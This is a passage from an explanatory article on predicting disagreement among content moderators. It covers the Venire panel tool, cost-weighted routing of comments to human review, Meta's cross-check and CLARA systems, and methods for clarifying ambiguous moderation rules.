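| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% |

When moderators are evenly divided on a comment, two more opinions are as likely to move the decision away from a given view as towards it. When 90% of moderators agree on each comment, about 10 of every 100 first decisions go against the majority. Sending all 100 comments to panels, which add two more opinions, would correct about eight of those 10 decisions and wrongly overturn about one of the others. With an accurate forecast of the majority view, the team could identify the 10 decisions and send only those to panels,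 getting the same eight corrections from a tenth of the panels.

The figures for the simulation itself are similar. If no rater votes twice, a panel raises the chance of matching the five raters' majority from 80% to 100% on a comment with a 4–1 vote, but only from 60% to 70% on one with a 3–2 vote. Unanimous comments gain nothing. If 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 votes were equally common, the average gain would be 10 percentage points, the same as for a 3–2 comment. Sending panels the comments forecast to split 3–2 would then improve agreement with the majority no more than sending them random comments, even if the forecast were perfect.

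The gap is also the probability that the next moderator will disagree with the first, which explains why ranking by it found the most disagreements too. It still predicts a split, but over a decision someone has already made. The disagreement score is the probability that two random moderators will disagree, so for a comment that 10% would remove, it is 0.18 whatever the first moderator decided.

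For Rule 2, about 600 of every 1,000 comments had to go to a panel, instead of about 300, to match the consistency of reviewing everything. The model predicted individual votes less accurately for this rule, so it presumably missed more of the stray decisions.

Ranking by the gap has a social drawback that the simulation doesn't measure. A moderator who is more lenient than the rest of the team would have many of her decisions sent to a panel, where she would usually lose. The team would rarely review the majority's decisions, even on comments where the majority is small, so a team that wants to discuss its differences should still look at the most divisive comments. Venire's final design recommends a panel when the model predicts that no side will reach 70% of the team, or that at least 80% will disagree with the decision a moderator has just entered.

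### What moderators thought of it

Before building Venire, Koshy and colleagues interviewed eight Reddit moderators. Six thought consistent decisions were desirable, and the moderator from r/ChangeMyView said people of all political views would take part only if they felt they were treated fairly. But five weighed consistency against other things, most often workload and stress. One also thought diverse views on a team could be worth some inconsistency.

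Six of the eight expected the model to reveal disagreements their teams were missing, and three said finding them could lead to policy changes. Four thought the model could also help train new moderators, a use Koshy and colleagues hadn't planned for. A newcomer could act more confidently if a panel was likely to catch serious mistakes, and senior moderators would have less need to check the newcomer's work.

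Five moderators worried about the extra work, and three of them mentioned false alarms. Three worried about delay. One said that a decision that takes three days is useless if everyone has stopped reading the post by then. Another suggested letting the first decision take effect and using the panel as an appeal, which would avoid the delay but leave mistakes in place until the panel voted. One moderator said she agreed with her colleagues "enough" and that building consensus was not always worth the effort.

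Four moderators thought that teams might not use panels at all, partly because confident people don't ask for a second opinion. This is a reason to use the model to suggest panels, since confident moderators may be making some of the stray decisions that panels are best at correcting.

Six moderators, five of them from the first interviews, later tried Venire for about 20 minutes each while thinking aloud. They acted as new moderators of r/ChangeMyView, using a model trained on the forum's moderation log. All six started panels when they were unsure. Five also considered a panel when the model's prediction contradicted their own decision, but only two considered one because the model predicted that the team would split. Their approach was roughly the strategy that performed best in the simulation.

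Four of the moderators also decided against starting a panel because of the model's forecast. When it matched their own decision, they were reassured and saved their colleagues the work. That is sensible when the forecast is right, but if the moderator and the model are wrong about the team in the same way, nobody checks the decision.

Koshy and colleagues acknowledge that moderators might defer to the model, but conclude that the interviews generally suggest otherwise. Three participants said the forecasts didn't sway their votes, and two tried to make up their minds before looking. Yet one said that if he was unsure and the model seemed certain, he would "probably just go with what the model predicts". An independent opinion would be most informative in these cases. If every panel member follows the same forecast, a 3–0 vote adds little information beyond the forecast itself. Training the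 model on such votes would make it look more accurate than it is.

Venire already hides which way other panel members voted until a moderator has voted, and it could hide the forecast in the same way. The sessions can't show how serious the problem would be in practice, because they relied on moderators' accounts of their own thinking and took place in a test queue where no real user was affected.

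### When one mistake costs more than another

Matching the majority treats a wrongful removal and a missed violation as equally bad. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, gives them different costs. If a share *p* of raters call a comment toxic, the expected costs are

leaving it up: *C*ₘ*p*

removing it: *C*ᵣ(1 − *p*)

sending it to a human: *C*ₕ,

where *C*ₘ is the cost of missing a toxic comment, *C*ᵣ the cost of removing a harmless one and *C*ₕ the cost of human review. Yadav's main example sets these at 5, 1 and 0.5.

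| Share who call it toxic | Cost of leaving it up | Cost of removing it | Cost of human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 6 (17%) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 4.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

In this example, human review reduces expected loss the most when one rater in six calls the comment toxic, because automatically removing the comment and automatically leaving it up then have the same expected loss. Review has no net benefit when raters divide evenly, because missing a toxic comment is so much worse than removing a harmless one that the platform may as well remove the comment automatically.

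Yadav tested these ideas on 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, using a commercial model that answers yes/no questions with probabilities and costs about $0.000025 per comment. The model's confidence did not help identify the quarter of comments on which raters disagreed most (AUROC 0.46). It often assigned a high probability of toxicity to sarcastic comments on which raters were divided.

Splitting the question into parts worked much better. Yadav also asked the model whether each comment was severely toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting, sexually explicit or an attack on someone's identity. Raters tended to disagree more when more of these six answers were close to 50%, and the AUROC rose to 0.75. The vendor charges for the length of the input but not for the answers, so the extra questions cost little.

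The order was reversed for reducing costs. Yadav averaged the cost over every possible amount of human review, from no comments to all of them. Sending the model's least confident answers to humans first gave an average cost of 0.504. Choosing comments with the six sub-questions gave 0.542, hardly better than the 0.546 from choosing at random. Confidence was the better guide in 12 of 15 combinations of costs, and did worse only when a missed toxic comment was assigned at most twice the cost of a wrongful removal.

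This result was partly luck, because the model greatly overestimated toxicity. When it gave a probability of 50%, only about 24% of raters called the comment toxic, which is close to the one-in-six point where review saves the most. After Yadav corrected the probabilities, sending comments near 50% to humans was slightly worse than random, at 0.554. Using the corrected probabilities to calculate the expected cost of each automatic decision gave 0.505, as good as the raw confidence but without relying on luck. A platform that has calibrated probabilities should therefore calculate the cost directly. Although Yadav describes the confidence-based result as close to the best possible, it achieved only about a third of the possible saving over random selection, since perfect selection would have reduced the cost to 0.417.

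The sub-questions don't always help either. Specialist toxicity models could detect disagreement without them. On a smaller set of 435 comments, the confidence of Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, detected disagreement with an AUROC of 0.75, and splitting the question lowered this to 0.68. Perspective had an advantage because its training data included Civil Comments. On the same comments, splitting the question raised the cheap model's AUROC only from 0.56 to 0.61.

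The questions also have to fit the rule. Three questions about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person gave an AUROC of 0.52 on Civil Comments, and the six toxicity questions did no better on a hate speech dataset. A team enforcing Rule 2 would need to write its own questions, perhaps about whether a comment criticises the person or the argument, and test them against real votes.

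One weakness of the cost formula is that Yadav assumes human review settles the matter for a fixed price. But if moderators are evenly split on a comment, sending it to one of them only adds a vote that half the team would reject. Yadav also acknowledges that an even split may reflect a conflict of values rather than a 50% chance of being wrong.

Another way to choose comments for review is to look for disagreement among models, as Wawer and Chudziak do with their five prompted agents, although they haven't tested this with professional moderators. Some of that disagreement doesn't reflect disagreement among people. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained toxicity models that differed only in their random starting values. The decision changed with the starting values for about 30% of English statements, and the models sometimes disagreed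 about statements on which the human raters were unanimous. In one large dataset, the models disagreed on 38% of statements about race but only 20% of sexist ones. Sending every statement the models disagree on to a human would therefore put a much larger share of posts about race under review, whether or not people disagreed about them.

### What large platforms do

The review systems Meta has described rely mainly on how serious a mistake would be and on confidence in the verdict. According to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*, updated in 2024, one system sends posts back for more reviews until a majority agrees. The number of reviews depends on factors such as how widely the post is spreading and how much harm it could do. A second system, cross-check, re-examines posts before Meta removes them. It ranks them by how likely removal is to be a mistake,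 their expected reach, the severity of the penalty, and the sensitivity of the topic and the account. Meta doesn't mention predicting reviewer disagreement in either description.

*Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement by certainty estimation* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes the closest equivalent, a system called CLARA that was running at scale on Facebook. CLARA uses past reviews to estimate how often each reviewer mistakes one kind of post for another, then combines the votes on a post into a verdict with a level of confidence. A post gets another review only if the confidence is too low. This took up to 20% fewer reviews than majority voting.

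CLARA assumes that each item has one true label, which is reasonable for a fake account but less so for a rude comment. If some reviewers consistently read a rule differently from their colleagues, CLARA will treat them as inaccurate and give their votes less weight. CLARA's saving is good evidence that a platform can distribute reviews more efficiently, but it doesn't show that predicting human disagreement would help.

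The amount of content also limits what any ranking can achieve. When the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, began examining cross-check in 2021, Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. Even at 99% accuracy, that would mean a million mistakes a day. Cross-check handled several thousand cases a day at around the same time, fewer than one for every 10,000 attempts.

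A high-risk post may still get no second review if there are too few people to do it. The Oversight Board reported that one removed post never received an additional review because its priority score was too low and Meta had assigned too little capacity to that market. In mid-2022, the queue had fewer than 50 reviewers who could read Urdu. A better forecast could change which posts those reviewers saw, but not how many they had time to review.

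### Rewriting the rule

Predicted splits can help moderators find rules that need clarifying. A clearer rule may settle hundreds of later comments, whereas a panel settles only one. Moderators who tried Venire wanted to use its record of panel votes to improve their policies. Koshy and colleagues suggest grouping similar splits, or showing which past decisions led the model to predict one. If a forum's moderators keep disagreeing over "Marxist", "socialist" and "fascist", they could add a line about political labels to the guidelines. Predictions would help them find such comments even when only one moderator had judged each.

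Some recurring disputes don't need a new rule. Most of the disputes that Alipour and colleagues found began when a bot removed content, and where a keyword filter was at fault, the fix is to correct its word list.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) try to identify the right remedy from votes alone. They used safety judgments from 123 people who all rated the same 350 conversations with AI systems. For each person, they trained a model that produces readable rules, such as "unsafe if the user discusses a false claim and the AI changes the subject", and compared these rules with ones learned from expert labels.

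Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to judge only the AI's reply. Better training could fix that. Others objected when the AI changed the subject instead of refusing. The instructions didn't clearly cover this, so new wording could help. Demographic groups also differed systematically, and Oesterling and colleagues recommend deliberation for those disagreements. Some of the learned rules may be due to chance, since there were only 350 conversations per person. A moderation team could still use the same method to find what separates its strict and lenient members.

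He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, automate the rewriting itself. They took 56 rules from the principles that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and asked five language models whether chatbot conversations complied with each. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented on more than half of the conversations. To revise a rule, they have one model judge cases under 12 different approaches to legal interpretation, such as reading the text narrowly or according to its purpose. Another step then looks for wording that minimises

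(largest disagreement on any case) + λ × (penalty for a bad rewrite),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty, which can cover excessive length, poor readability or too much change from the original. The penalty is essential because a rule such as "remove every comment" would produce perfect agreement. He and colleagues report that rewriting made judgements significantly more consistent, but the judges were all language models.

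The main objection is that some disagreements are about values, and no wording can settle them without taking a side. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that clarifying a rule often involves such a choice. A guideline that political labels are never insults might well end the split over "Marxist", but only by overruling the moderators who consider the word hostile. Lawmakers also sometimes leave a rule vague because each side can accept it under its own reading, according to He and colleagues, so making it precise would reopen the argument.

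Some vague rules may still need clarifying, since users need to know what a forum allows, but moderators should make that choice knowingly. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* offers a useful safeguard. Its language model drafts new wording, but every criterion has to come from a human expert's answers, and the prompt tells the model to leave a point unsettled if the expert didn't settle it.

Disagreement can come from both unclear instructions and the subjectivity of the task. When two members of Majumdar's team disagreed about 31 random Bluesky posts, discussion resolved 21 of the disagreements and improved their guidelines. A third person had to decide the other 10. Disagreements continued under the improved guidelines, mostly over rude, intolerant or threatening content, so better wording had not removed the subjective part of the task.

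*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from a similar process. The researchers revised their guidelines after a pilot with about 50 examples, then collected five labels per item. All five labels differed on only about 1% of items, which the paper takes as a sign that unclear guidelines were not the main cause of the remaining disagreement. But a guideline that is unclear about two labels would produce 3–2 splits, not five different labels, so the 1% figure can't rule out unclear guidelines as the main cause.

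Asking moderators how sure they are may help tell the cases apart. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) distinguishes groups whose members are each unsure about an ambiguous item from groups whose members are sure but disagree, and proposes different interventions for the two. Moderators who hesitate over "Marxist" may only need to see more of the thread. If they are all certain and still split 3–2, the team has to decide what the rule should mean.

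A team that rewrites a rule should also check whether the new wording reduced disagreement. If it gives comments that split 3–2 to a new panel under the revised rule, many will no longer split, but this would happen even under the old wording, because a new panel of five often votes differently. A fair test would give half the new raters the old wording and half the revised wording, then compare how often raters within each group disagree about the same comments.
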